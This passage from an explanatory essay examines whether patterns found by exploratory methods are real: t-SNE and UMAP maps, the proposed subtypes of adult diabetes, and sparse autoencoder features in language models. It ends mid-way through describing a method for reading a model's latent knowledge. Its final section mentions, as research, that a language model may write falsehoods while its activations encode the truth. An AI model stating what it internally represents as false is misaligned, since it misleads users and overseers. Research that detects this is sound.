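Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the two scores but argued that they measure only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They also measured how well each map preserved neighbourhoods. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps, a cell's type could be identified from its neighbours more than 90% of the time, against less than 62% for the elephant and for a flat map of principal components. The t-SNE and UMAP maps kept between 15% and 40% of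 each cell's ten nearest neighbours, against less than 5% for the other two. They therefore lose most of the exact neighbours, but usually replace them with cells of the same type.

One weakness of this reply is that the original researchers had found the cell types by clustering, and Chari and Pachter point out that common software uses the same neighbour network for clustering and for the map. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types, and got the same result. This is good evidence that the maps show types that exist, but not evidence about false islands, because the simulation was built with separate types.

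Both sides agree that flat maps distort distances and that nobody should base quantitative analysis on them. Lause and colleagues want to keep them for forming hypotheses, which the analyst then checks in the full data. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review whose 21 authors include one of UMAP's inventors, compare the maps to microscopes and telescopes. Their own maps had exposed clusters of retracted papers among scientific abstracts and continuous variation among cells. A map can also reveal duplicated samples or wrong labels, much as the doctor's plot revealed patient H's wrong unit. These uses seem enough to answer the claim that the maps are useless for exploration, since a false lead does little harm if somebody tests it.

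*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that scientists frequently use flat maps for confirmatory work, not only to find leads. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, densities or how separate two classes are.

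Even outliers may not show up on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues proved that a finished t-SNE map of a large dataset cannot place one dot much further from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the group they form, however extreme the case is. In practice, the distance was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In financial data with 50 fraudulent cases among 5,050, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other cases, while principal component analysis kept most of them apart.

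### Checking a map

The most direct check is to count how many neighbours survive. If Nᵢ is the set of case i's k nearest neighbours in the data and Mᵢ the set on the map, the share retained is

R = (1/nk) · Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ|

For 10,000 cells and k = 10, dots placed at random would keep about 0.001 of each cell's nearest neighbours on average, so even a share of 0.2 means the map holds real information. An average can hide bad regions, so it helps to calculate the share for each dot and colour the map by it. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a related test that flags cells whose positions on the map are suspect.

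In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) hold all but one of the dots still and track where the map would place the remaining case as its measurements change gradually. If its dot jumps from one cluster to another, the empty space between them comes from the method and needn't be a gap in the data.

A second check is to redraw the map with several settings and starting points. When Chari and Pachter raised the number of neighbours from 5 to 50, cell populations that seemed to exist in only one group of embryos disappeared. But an abstract from the Lorne Genome Conference (2025) reports that large-scale trends such as cell development survived in UMAP maps over a reasonable range of settings. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) found that t-SNE generally kept neighbours better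 than UMAP, but that small changes to the data affected both, and that t-SNE got worse faster on a collection of newsgroup posts.

A map can look the same on every run and still be wrong. The 2026 paper on ensembles found that some maps vary from run to run, while others are extremely stable even though they are fitting noise. An analyst can check for stable maps of noise by mapping shuffled data in the same way, as in the line-up test, and seeing whether islands appear there too.

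Finally, she can go back to the original measurements. Chari and Pachter combined two sets of pancreas cells with two different merging methods. In the gene measurements, both methods mixed the two sets about equally well. On the UMAP maps, one method appeared to have mixed them thoroughly and the other hardly at all. Someone choosing between the methods could measure the mixing directly, without a map.

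A biologist who circles an island of points on the map and then tests which genes differ inside it is double dipping, because those genes helped to form the island.

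## Do discovered groups predict better than the measurements they came from?

Doctors usually want to group patients for a purpose, such as predicting who will get worse or choosing which drug to prescribe. Researchers can compare a clustering with hospital records of what later happened to the patients. Several teams have done this for the subtypes of adult diabetes that a Swedish and Finnish team proposed in 2018.

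Groups with different outcomes are easy to find. If a researcher splits any population at age 60, the older group will have a higher rate of heart attacks, even though the population doesn't contain two kinds of people. Splitting the evenly spread patients at 0.5 would also give two groups with different rates of any complication that rises with the measurement. A fair test therefore compares predictions from the groups with predictions made directly from the measurements.

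### Five kinds of diabetes

Doctors diagnose diabetes from high blood sugar. In type 1, the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin. Type 2 covers most other patients, and doctors largely diagnose it by ruling out other causes, so its patients vary widely.

Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018), in *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, proposed a finer division. They used six variables from 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in southern Sweden:

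- age at diagnosis
- body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres
- HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar over the past two to three months
- an estimate of how much insulin the pancreas can produce
- an estimate of how strongly the body resists insulin
- whether the blood contains antibodies that mark an immune attack on insulin-producing cells

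K-means can't handle a yes-or-no variable, so they put all patients with antibodies in one group. They put the other five variables on a common scale and ran k-means with k = 4 on the remaining patients. They chose four because a different clustering method had returned five groups in all.

| Subtype | Share of patients | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6.4% | antibodies, early onset, little insulin |
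| Severe insulin-deficient | 17.5% | no antibodies, early onset, little insulin, high HbA1c |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15.3% | high BMI, strong resistance to insulin |
| Mild obesity-related | 21.6% | high BMI without strong resistance |
| Mild age-related | 39.1% | late onset, modest abnormalities |

Complication rates differed between the groups. After adjustment for age and sex, the insulin-resistant group developed kidney disease (stage 3B or worse) at more than three times the rate of the age-related group. The insulin-deficient group had the most eye disease. Clustering three other Swedish and Finnish cohorts gave similar groups.

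Ahlqvist and colleagues concluded that their division was "superior to the classic diabetes classification" because it identifies high-risk patients at diagnosis and provides information about disease mechanisms that could guide treatment. They said they could not yet claim that the groups had different causes or that this was the best way to divide patients.

### Would four groups come back if nobody asked for four?

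Other researchers have tried to replicate the four antibody-free subtypes in three ways:

- They assign new patients to the nearest of the Swedish centres.
- They run k-means on new patients with k fixed at 4.
- They run a clustering on new patients and let the data determine the number of groups.

Only the last method tests whether there are four groups. Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026), in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*, cite a count by Varghese and colleagues of 43 replication studies. Of these, 18 let the number of groups vary, and 7 of the 18 recovered the four subtypes. Four of the 18 lacked the two insulin estimates, which seem necessary for identifying the insulin-resistant group. Even if none of those four recovered the subtypes, only half of the other 14 did. A Danish study used the same method and variables as the original and found three groups.

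The groups also depend on which variables are used. According to *Phenotypic and genetic classification of diabetes*, when one consortium added HDL cholesterol, the age-related group split in two. *Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes* found that the two severe subtypes reappeared across cohorts and methods, while the mild ones were less stable because they overlap.

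But even a perfect record of replication would be weak evidence that the four subtypes are separate diseases. Aoki, Hamrén and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing reproducibility and utility of clustering of patients with type 2 diabetes*, simulated 100,000 patients from a single distribution with no subgroups, using the averages and spreads of patients in a drug trial. They ran k-means with k = 4 and counted a subtype as reproduced if one group had the right extreme values, such as the highest median BMI for the obesity-related type. They repeated this with different correlations between the measurements.

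| Correlations in the simulated data | Subtypes that k-means returned |
|---|---|
| none | insulin-resistant, obesity-related, age-related |
| HbA1c with fasting blood sugar, 0.5 | insulin-deficient, insulin-resistant, age-related |
| the same, plus BMI with insulin, 0.25, and age at diagnosis with HbA1c, −0.25 | all four |
| the same, with BMI and insulin raised to 0.5 | insulin-deficient, insulin-resistant, age-related |

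Doctors already knew about all of these correlations. The last row simulates the men in the trial, whose BMI and insulin levels were more closely linked than the women's. As in the simulation, k-means did not find the obesity-related type among the real men.

This happens because of the shape of the data. When Aoki and colleagues plotted the real patients by HbA1c, insulin resistance and age at diagnosis, the points formed a dense tetrahedron, a solid with four corners. K-means put one group near each corner.

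The simulation shows that the four subtypes would keep reappearing even if patients had no real subgroups, so their reappearance is weak evidence that such subgroups exist. It can't show that real patients have no subgroups. The trial's patients were also unusual, since they all had heart or artery disease and had had diabetes for 8.7 years on average.

Lugner, Gudbjörnsdottir and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features*, built a similar null model for 114,231 newly diagnosed patients in Sweden's national register. They simulated a single bell-shaped cloud with the same correlations as the real data, and its elbow plot looked very much like the real one. This is weak evidence against separate groups, because Schubert found that elbow plots look much the same for separate groups and for a single cloud. The silhouette, which is more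 informative here, was never above 0.15 for any number of groups up to ten, so patients were hardly closer to their own group than to the next. The register had no insulin estimates, so Lugner and colleagues used other measurements, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, and might have missed groups that differ mainly in insulin.

### Half a point of body mass index

Whether or not the groups exist, a doctor who uses them has to put each patient in one. Mori and colleagues give the example of two women who are both 58 at diagnosis and have identical HbA1c and insulin estimates. One has a BMI of 30.0 and the other 30.5. The nearest-centre rule puts the first in the age-related group and the second in the obesity-related group. For someone 1.65 metres tall, that BMI difference is about 1.4 kilograms, so a patient could change subtype between two visits in the same week.

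Many patients don't fit clearly into one group. Mori and colleagues describe a score for how certain a patient's assignment is, from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 1 (complete certainty). The median score among 859 patients in a German study was 0.13. Such scores are usually defined as 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the group probabilities to its maximum possible value. If this one is too, a patient with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% for the four groups would score 0.13.

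Patients also move between groups over time. In the same German study, almost a quarter changed subtype within five years. Some of this is expected, since treatment aims to lower HbA1c and often BMI, and both help determine the subtype.

Any diagnosis with a cut-off has borderline cases. Mori and colleagues point out that an HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol counts as diabetes and 46 does not, which is a fair defence of having cut-offs. But a doctor using a single HbA1c cut-off can easily see when a patient is near it. A subtype label doesn't show how close the patient was to another group, so it needs a measure of uncertainty beside it.

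### Predicting from groups and from measurements

Putting patients into groups discards the differences between members of the same group. Suppose an outcome is the sum of five unrelated measurements, each spread evenly over the same range, plus some noise. An analyst makes four groups by splitting two of the measurements at their midpoints. The groups keep 75% of the variation in those two measurements and none in the other three, so they explain only 2 × 0.75 / 5 = 30% of the variation in the outcome that all five measurements could explain. Splitting all five would produce 32 groups and still explain only 75%. Real measurements are correlated, so four groups would usually lose less.

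Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, measured the loss in two randomised drug trials. The ADOPT trial compared three older types of drug (metformin, sulfonylureas and thiazolidinediones) in 4,351 newly diagnosed patients. The RECORD trial tested the same types in 4,447 patients who had been living with diabetes for an average of about seven years. Dennis and colleagues repeated the clustering in ADOPT and got groups similar to the Swedish ones. They then compared predictions from the groups with predictions from simple measurements, using R², the share of variation that a prediction explains.

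| Outcome in ADOPT | R² from the subtypes | R² from measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HbA1c from the first to the fifth year | 0.08 | 0.09 (age at diagnosis alone) |
| Time to chronic kidney disease | 0.01 | 0.18 (kidney function at the start) |
| Response to metformin | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Response to sulfonylureas | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Response to thiazolidinediones | 0.17 | 0.32 |

For the drug responses, the direct model used only sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and HbA1c. The clustering used all of these plus the insulin estimates and antibodies, yet the direct model predicted better. This is good evidence that grouping lost useful information.

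The kidney row shows that kidney function, which the clustering didn't use, predicts kidney disease better than the groups do. In ADOPT, the insulin-resistant group developed kidney disease at about twice the rate of the insulin-deficient group, but at only 1.1 times the rate once Dennis and colleagues adjusted for kidney function at the start. Both ratios are very uncertain because there were only 22 cases in one group and 10 in the other. Both trials also excluded patients with impaired kidneys, which made it harder to find the large differences that Ahlqvist and colleagues reported.

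The original study had the opposite weakness. It didn't test kidney function at diagnosis, so some patients counted as developing kidney disease may have had it already. Poor kidney function may even have helped put them in the insulin-resistant group, because Ahlqvist and colleagues estimated insulin resistance partly from C-peptide, a by-product of insulin production that the kidneys clear from the blood. Failing kidneys can therefore make a patient look more insulin-resistant.

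Predicting how well a patient will do on each drug still doesn't show which drug to choose. A patient with a high HbA1c at the start may improve a lot on all three. Dennis and colleagues therefore tested the choice itself:

1. They used ADOPT to fit one set of predictions from the subtypes and another from the four measurements.
2. For each RECORD patient, they predicted the HbA1c reduction on each drug.
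3. They separated patients whom the trial had randomly assigned to their predicted best drug, or to one nearly as good, from patients on a drug predicted to be clearly worse.
4. They compared how much HbA1c fell in the two sets of patients.

Patients did better by 1.8 mmol/mol on a drug that suited their subtype and by 3.9 on one that suited their measurements. Direct prediction also did better at every other threshold that Dennis and colleagues tried for "clearly worse". The gains are small, though. They are total reductions over three years, so the average gap at any one time was roughly a third as large. Nearly all RECORD patients were white, and neither trial included the newer drugs that many patients now take.

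Larger studies of other outcomes mostly show the same result. Lugner and colleagues predicted deaths from four clusters and, separately, from the nine measurements used to form them. They compared the predictions by concordance, the chance that the patient with the higher predicted risk in a pair has the event first. Guessing scores 0.5. The clusters scored 0.66 and the measurements 0.77, both for deaths and for heart attacks and strokes. Using seven clusters to predict deaths didn't help.

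Aoki and colleagues found a smaller difference for heart disease, with scores of 0.566 for the subtypes and 0.573 for a standard risk score. For declining kidney function, the subtypes scored 0.540 and a standard kidney classification scored 0.616. Kreienkamp, Smith and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Novel phenotypic clusters of youth-onset type 2 diabetes* that clusters added no prognostic value to simple clinical measures in patients who develop type 2 diabetes when young.

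### Harrell's tests for a group label

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, thinks the people who propose the groups bear the burden of proof. *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters* (Harrell, 2024) sets out what they should show before giving each patient a single label.

The groups should be compact. As a rough rule, he suggests that more than 80% of patients should be within a set limit of their own group's centre, the limit being one-fifth of the typical distance between centres. On the evenly spread line, the centres are 0.5 apart, so the limit is 0.1, and only 40% of patients are within it. If half the patients lie between 0 and 0.2 and the other half between 0.8 and 1, the limit is 0.16 and everyone is within it. The rule therefore separates two cases that both did well on stability. It is harder to pass with many measurements, because chance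 differences in each one add to a patient's distance from the centre.

The label should also keep the information that is relevant to the outcome. Harrell's test for this has four steps:

1. Predict the outcome from the group labels alone (set A).
2. Predict it from each patient's distances to all the group centres (set B).
3. Predict it from A and B together.
4. For each model, calculate the likelihood ratio statistic, LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of the model − log-likelihood with no predictors).

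The ratio LR(A) / LR(A and B) is the share of the predictive information contained in the labels alone. If LR were 60 for the labels and 100 for both sets, the labels would have lost 40% of the information, the part that depends on where patients lie within and between groups. A small shortfall is weak evidence of lost information, because adding four useless distances would raise LR by about 4 on average.

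Harrell then replaces the distances with predictors doctors already know, to see whether the labels add anything. They apparently didn't in the ADOPT kidney data, where the differences between groups largely disappeared once the model included kidney function. He also asks whether simple features can predict the labels. Aoki and colleagues found that k-means with only three of the five measurements put 79% of patients in the same subtype as k-means with all five.

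His hardest test is a randomised trial in which the groups predict who benefits from which treatment better than the original measurements do. Mori and colleagues know of only one prospective trial designed around the diabetes subtypes. Dwibedi and colleagues gave 126 insulin-deficient and 113 insulin-resistant patients one of two newer drugs, semaglutide or dapagliflozin. Semaglutide lowered HbA1c more than dapagliflozin did in both groups, by 8.6 mmol/mol in the insulin-deficient group and 7.8 in the insulin-resistant group. These figures differ by 0.8, and the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.5. HbA1c at the start of the trial did predict who gained more from semaglutide.

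This result is evidence against using the subtypes to choose between these two drugs for lowering blood sugar. But the entry rules excluded patients with more advanced diabetes, which made the two groups more alike than in the Swedish cohort. The trial also lasted only six months, so it couldn't test whether the drugs protect the kidneys and hearts of insulin-resistant patients, the benefit that supporters of the subtypes emphasise.

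Dennis and others have built a model that predicts a patient's response to five classes of drug directly from nine routine measurements, using records of more than 100,000 prescriptions in Britain. It would make the same recommendations for the woman with a BMI of 30.5 as for the one with 30.0. Mori and colleagues, who include Dennis, report that patients on a drug the model favoured had HbA1c reductions 5.0 to 5.3 mmol/mol larger than other patients. In clinical trials, the advantage was only 1.9 to 2.4 mmol/mol. The patients in the trials had lower HbA1c to begin with, so they had less to gain. The figures from medical records may also reflect doctors' reasons for choosing a drug, an influence that randomisation removes.

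### What the subtypes may still be good for

Supporters of the subtypes have more evidence on complications than they had in 2018. *Comorbidities and mortality in subgroups of adults with diabetes* (Asplund, Thangam and colleagues, 2026) followed Swedish patients for up to 14 years. Lund University, where many of the researchers work, reports that the earlier results held with more participants. *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes* (2023) reviewed 62 studies that used complex methods to divide patients into subtypes. It concluded that these methods produced reproducible subtypes associated with outcomes, but that the evidence was not yet of a high enough grade.

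Groups can differ in complications without being separate diseases, as the example of splitting people at age 60 shows. Differences in cause would be more informative. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that a variant of the gene TCF7L2, a known risk factor for type 2 diabetes, was associated with three of the antibody-free groups but not with the insulin-resistant one. This was the only difference between those groups that remained significant after correction for 77 tests. Genetic risk scores for type 2 diabetes and for poor insulin secretion were also not associated with the insulin-resistant group.

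This is good evidence that people can reach high blood sugar by different routes, but weaker evidence that they form separate groups. If a gene reduces insulin production, dividing patients by insulin level will put more of its carriers in the low group, even if the levels are continuous with no gap between the groups. Many diabetes researchers think most patients have a mixture of causes. Ahlqvist and colleagues accept that the mechanisms overlap but assume that one dominates in most patients, which is doubtful because the assignments of individual patients to groups are so uncertain.

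Their other argument is that a prediction model covers only the outcome it was built for. A subtype can give a doctor and patient an overall picture of several risks at once, and it is easy to remember and explain. Mori and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, with subtypes for studying the disease and prediction models for choosing treatment. That seems right, as long as nobody relies on the label for a decision when the measurements would be a better guide. Researchers can investigate why the insulin-resistant group has so much liver fat, for example, even if the group's boundary is inexact.

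### Genetic groups that passed an outside check

Clustering has had more success in diabetes when researchers have applied it to genes. Udler (2019), in *Type 2 Diabetes*, describes how she and colleagues clustered 94 genetic variants associated with the disease. They grouped the variants by their associations with 47 traits, such as BMI and cholesterol, and allowed a variant to belong to several groups. Two of the five resulting groups pointed to problems with making insulin, and the other three pointed to insulin resistance caused by obesity, body fat distribution or the way the liver handles fat.

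The researchers then checked the groups against data they hadn't used for the clustering, on which stretches of DNA are active in 28 types of cell. If the group they called "defective insulin processing" was named correctly, its variants should lie in DNA that is active where the body makes insulin. Of the 28 cell types, the overlap was strongest for cells from the pancreatic islets, which produce insulin. An arbitrary grouping would have been unlikely to show this pattern. The result supports their interpretation of the groups, but it doesn't establish that five is the right number, and Udler writes that the groups' usefulness in treating patients is still unproven.

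Some forms of diabetes have a single genetic cause, and identifying them changes treatment. Udler notes that patients whose diabetes comes from a fault in the GCK gene can generally go without treatment, while those with a fault in HNF1A or HNF4A can often switch from insulin to sulfonylurea tablets. Doctors often mistake these patients for ordinary type 2 cases because their age, weight and blood sugar can be much the same. A genetic test tells them apart, and its result doesn't change when the patient gains weight or starts a new drug.

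## Are the features found inside language models really there?

A language model turns each word it reads into lists of numbers called activations, one list for each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. To test whether the activations encode fever, a researcher can train a supervised probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a text mentions fever, and count its errors on held-out texts. But she has to think of fever first, and nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses. For some questions, such as whether a statement is true, the human labels may also be wrong. Many researchers therefore search the activations without labels for "features", which are directions in the activations that each seem to stand for one concept.

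### How a sparse autoencoder works

The single numbers in a list are hard to interpret, because each tends to be high for several unrelated topics. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model has many more concepts than numbers and represents each concept by a direction, a fixed pattern across all the numbers. The activations x for one word are then a sum of directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

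Here f_j is the direction for concept j, and a_j is how strongly the concept is present, which is 0 for most concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is an unsupervised network that tries to recover the directions from many examples of x. It has two parts:

1. The encoder computes a strength for every direction on its list, z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.
2. The decoder adds up the learned directions d_j, weighted by their strengths, to rebuild the activations: x̂ = Σ z_j d_j + b′.

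Training adjusts W, b, b′ and the directions to minimise

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j ]

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths. After training, researchers look at the texts on which a direction is strongest and name the concept, usually with another language model's help.

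The analyst can measure the reconstruction error on held-out activations, but she has no list of the true directions to compare with the learned ones. The wrong directions can even have the lowest loss. Suppose x has two numbers, the direction for "infection" is (1, 0) and the direction for "pneumonia" is (0, 1). Pneumonia is an infection, so a text about pneumonia has activations (1, 1), while a text about another infection has (1, 0). With the true directions, reconstructing the pneumonia text takes two strengths of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the autoencoder learns (0.71, 0.71) instead of (0, 1), it can reconstruct the same text perfectly with one strength of 1.41, and the penalty is 1.41λ. The loss is lower, but the "infection" feature is now 0 on every text about pneumonia.

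### Planted features

A researcher can test whether a method recovers true directions by building artificial activations from directions she already knows. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four current sparse autoencoder designs, giving each the correct total number of directions and the correct number to use at a time.

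When every direction was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of the three recovered 3 of the 3,200. A direction counted as recovered if a learned one had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

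In this second test, a method can explain most of the variance and still recover the directions poorly. Korznikov and colleagues spread the directions' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. The most common 8% of the directions then account for about 55% of the variance, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Explained variance therefore hardly depends on the rare concepts, which may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

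Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 directions in 64 dimensions, nesting some of them as pneumonia is nested in infection. He fixed the criteria for success in advance and trained 200 autoencoders of the original design, with the loss given above. None recovered all 256 directions, and none merged a nested pair. Theory shows that merging gives the lowest loss in the two-concept case, so training apparently doesn't reach the minimum.

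Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. The autoencoders with 256 learned directions used between 75 and 123 of them at a time, although the true number was between 4 and 8. Any list of 64 numbers can be written as a combination of 64 independent directions, so a method that uses more than 64 at once can rebuild almost anything without finding the right ones. This result covers one older design in one set of conditions, and newer designs limit the number of active directions partly to prevent good reconstruction without the right directions.

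### Random directions that score almost as well

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so researchers score autoencoders in indirect ways:

- For interpretability, one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and a second uses the description to guess which of 100 other texts also activate it. Guessing at random scores 0.5.
- For probing, a classifier tries to detect a known concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single best-matching feature.
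- For causal editing, researchers swap strengths between two words, say "Paris" and "Tokyo". After a clean edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French.

Korznikov and colleagues built a null model for these tests. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 directions each, and compared them with versions whose training was restricted. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. Another kept its encoder fixed at random values, which largely determines in advance which texts activate each feature. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

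The best handicapped versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. For probing the figures were 0.69 and 0.72, and for causal editing 0.73 and 0.72. These numbers come from different handicapped versions, though, and no single version kept up on everything:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
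| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The soft-frozen version's encoder was also free to learn. Some of its success may come from real learning, so its near-tie with the trained version is weaker evidence against autoencoders.

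About 30% of the random encoder's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, although random numbers largely determined when they were active. Korznikov and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues, who found features even in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. So a fluent description that predicts when a feature is active is weak evidence that the model uses the concept described.

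Multiple comparisons may explain the high probing scores, because the test picks the best match from tens of thousands of directions. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, not autoencoders in general. They propose requiring new designs to beat the frozen versions by a wide margin.

### Different runs, different features

If a model had one true list of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only their random starting values. They then paired up the features of the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity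 of at least 0.7 in each case.

The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000 directions. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other run had no similar feature. Longer training increased the overlap, larger lists of features reduced it, and the older design with the penalty on strengths was more stable than TopK. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations instead of a complete list of what the model uses.

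Features that fail to reappear in another training run may be mistakes, or different runs may represent the same thing in different ways. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of appearing in another run. Most features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The average chance was about 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the study used a different model and matched features only by their decoder directions.

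Gerasimov and colleagues compared deleting some stable features with deleting four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Deleting the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

Taken together, however, the unstable directions from one run covered much the same region of the activations as those from another, so they were not pure noise. We would expect this if the model used a plane with no preferred axes, like the round cloud of inflammation and frailty values that looked the same after any rotation. Each run would recover the same plane with different axes. A researcher who named one of those axes would be right that the model uses this region but wrong to treat the axis as a unit.

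Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that true "atomic" features exist and prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder with too few directions recovers the most common of them, and a larger one recovers those and more. Features from a small autoencoder should therefore persist in larger ones. On two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, while principal components usually had none in common.

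This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that common features are stable and rare ones are not. Stability is good evidence that the common features don't depend on chance in training, but weaker evidence that they are atomic, because a method can return the same wrong answer every time, as k-means did with evenly spread patients.

The usual benchmark scores don't show whether features are reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Reconstruction and probing scores were close to their final values at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features in one Gemma autoencoder trained on that amount matched those of the version trained on 500 million. At 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

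### Autoencoders designed to agree

Even if two runs learn the same list of directions, they may describe the same activations differently. Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activations (1, 1) are the sum of the first two directions, each with strength 1, and also of the last two, each with strength 5/7. Both descriptions are exact and both use two directions, so the active features might be "infection" and "pneumonia" in one autoencoder and two other concepts in another.

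Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen with larger lists. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data must give approximately the same directions and strengths, apart from order and sign. This holds when reconstruction is good, the data cover the space densely, concepts occur in varied combinations, and directions that occur together are nearly at right angles. The last condition rules out the example above.

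Nelson and colleagues' modified design reconstructed activations better than standard TopK autoencoders and was more stable across runs. Among other changes, it lets strengths be negative, so that a single direction can represent both a concept and its opposite. The improved stability removes one reason to distrust the features. They treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, since two runs that disagree can't both be right about the same set of concepts, but they don't claim that the directions are the model's own concepts.

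### Finding concepts that nobody listed

Autoencoders have done badly in direct comparisons with simpler methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations. In one, which covered 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, prompting a model to include a concept worked better than turning up the matching feature. After such results, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced it would give autoencoders lower priority.

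In both evaluations, the researchers named the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. For example, she might want to know what makes people click on a news headline. An autoencoder can supply thousands of candidate concepts, such as surprise, and she can check which ones predict clicks. Raw activations may predict clicks as well or better, but they don't give her a list of concepts she can name.

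The argument is convincing for headlines because clicks are recorded. If surprise predicts clicks on new headlines, the finding holds even if another run would have produced a different list of features or the model has no single direction for surprise. Here the autoencoder is a tool for exploration in Tukey's sense, and the click data provide the test.

The same defence doesn't cover their other example, in which researchers use features to describe which concepts a model represents while it writes a poem or does a sum. That description is a claim about the model, and recorded answers can't settle whether it is true.

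### Searching for what a model knows

A model may write something false even though its activations encode the truth, for example because it learned to imitate common misconceptions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read the truth from the activations without labels. They relied on the idea that truth is logically consistent, so if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is the wrong one.

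Their method, contrast-consistent search, works in four steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the activations for each version, x⁺ and x⁻, and subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from x⁺ and of all the "No" versions from x⁻. This removes most of the difference between the two words themselves.
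3. Fit a probe p that turns activations into a probability that the text is true.
4. Choose the probe that minimises the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

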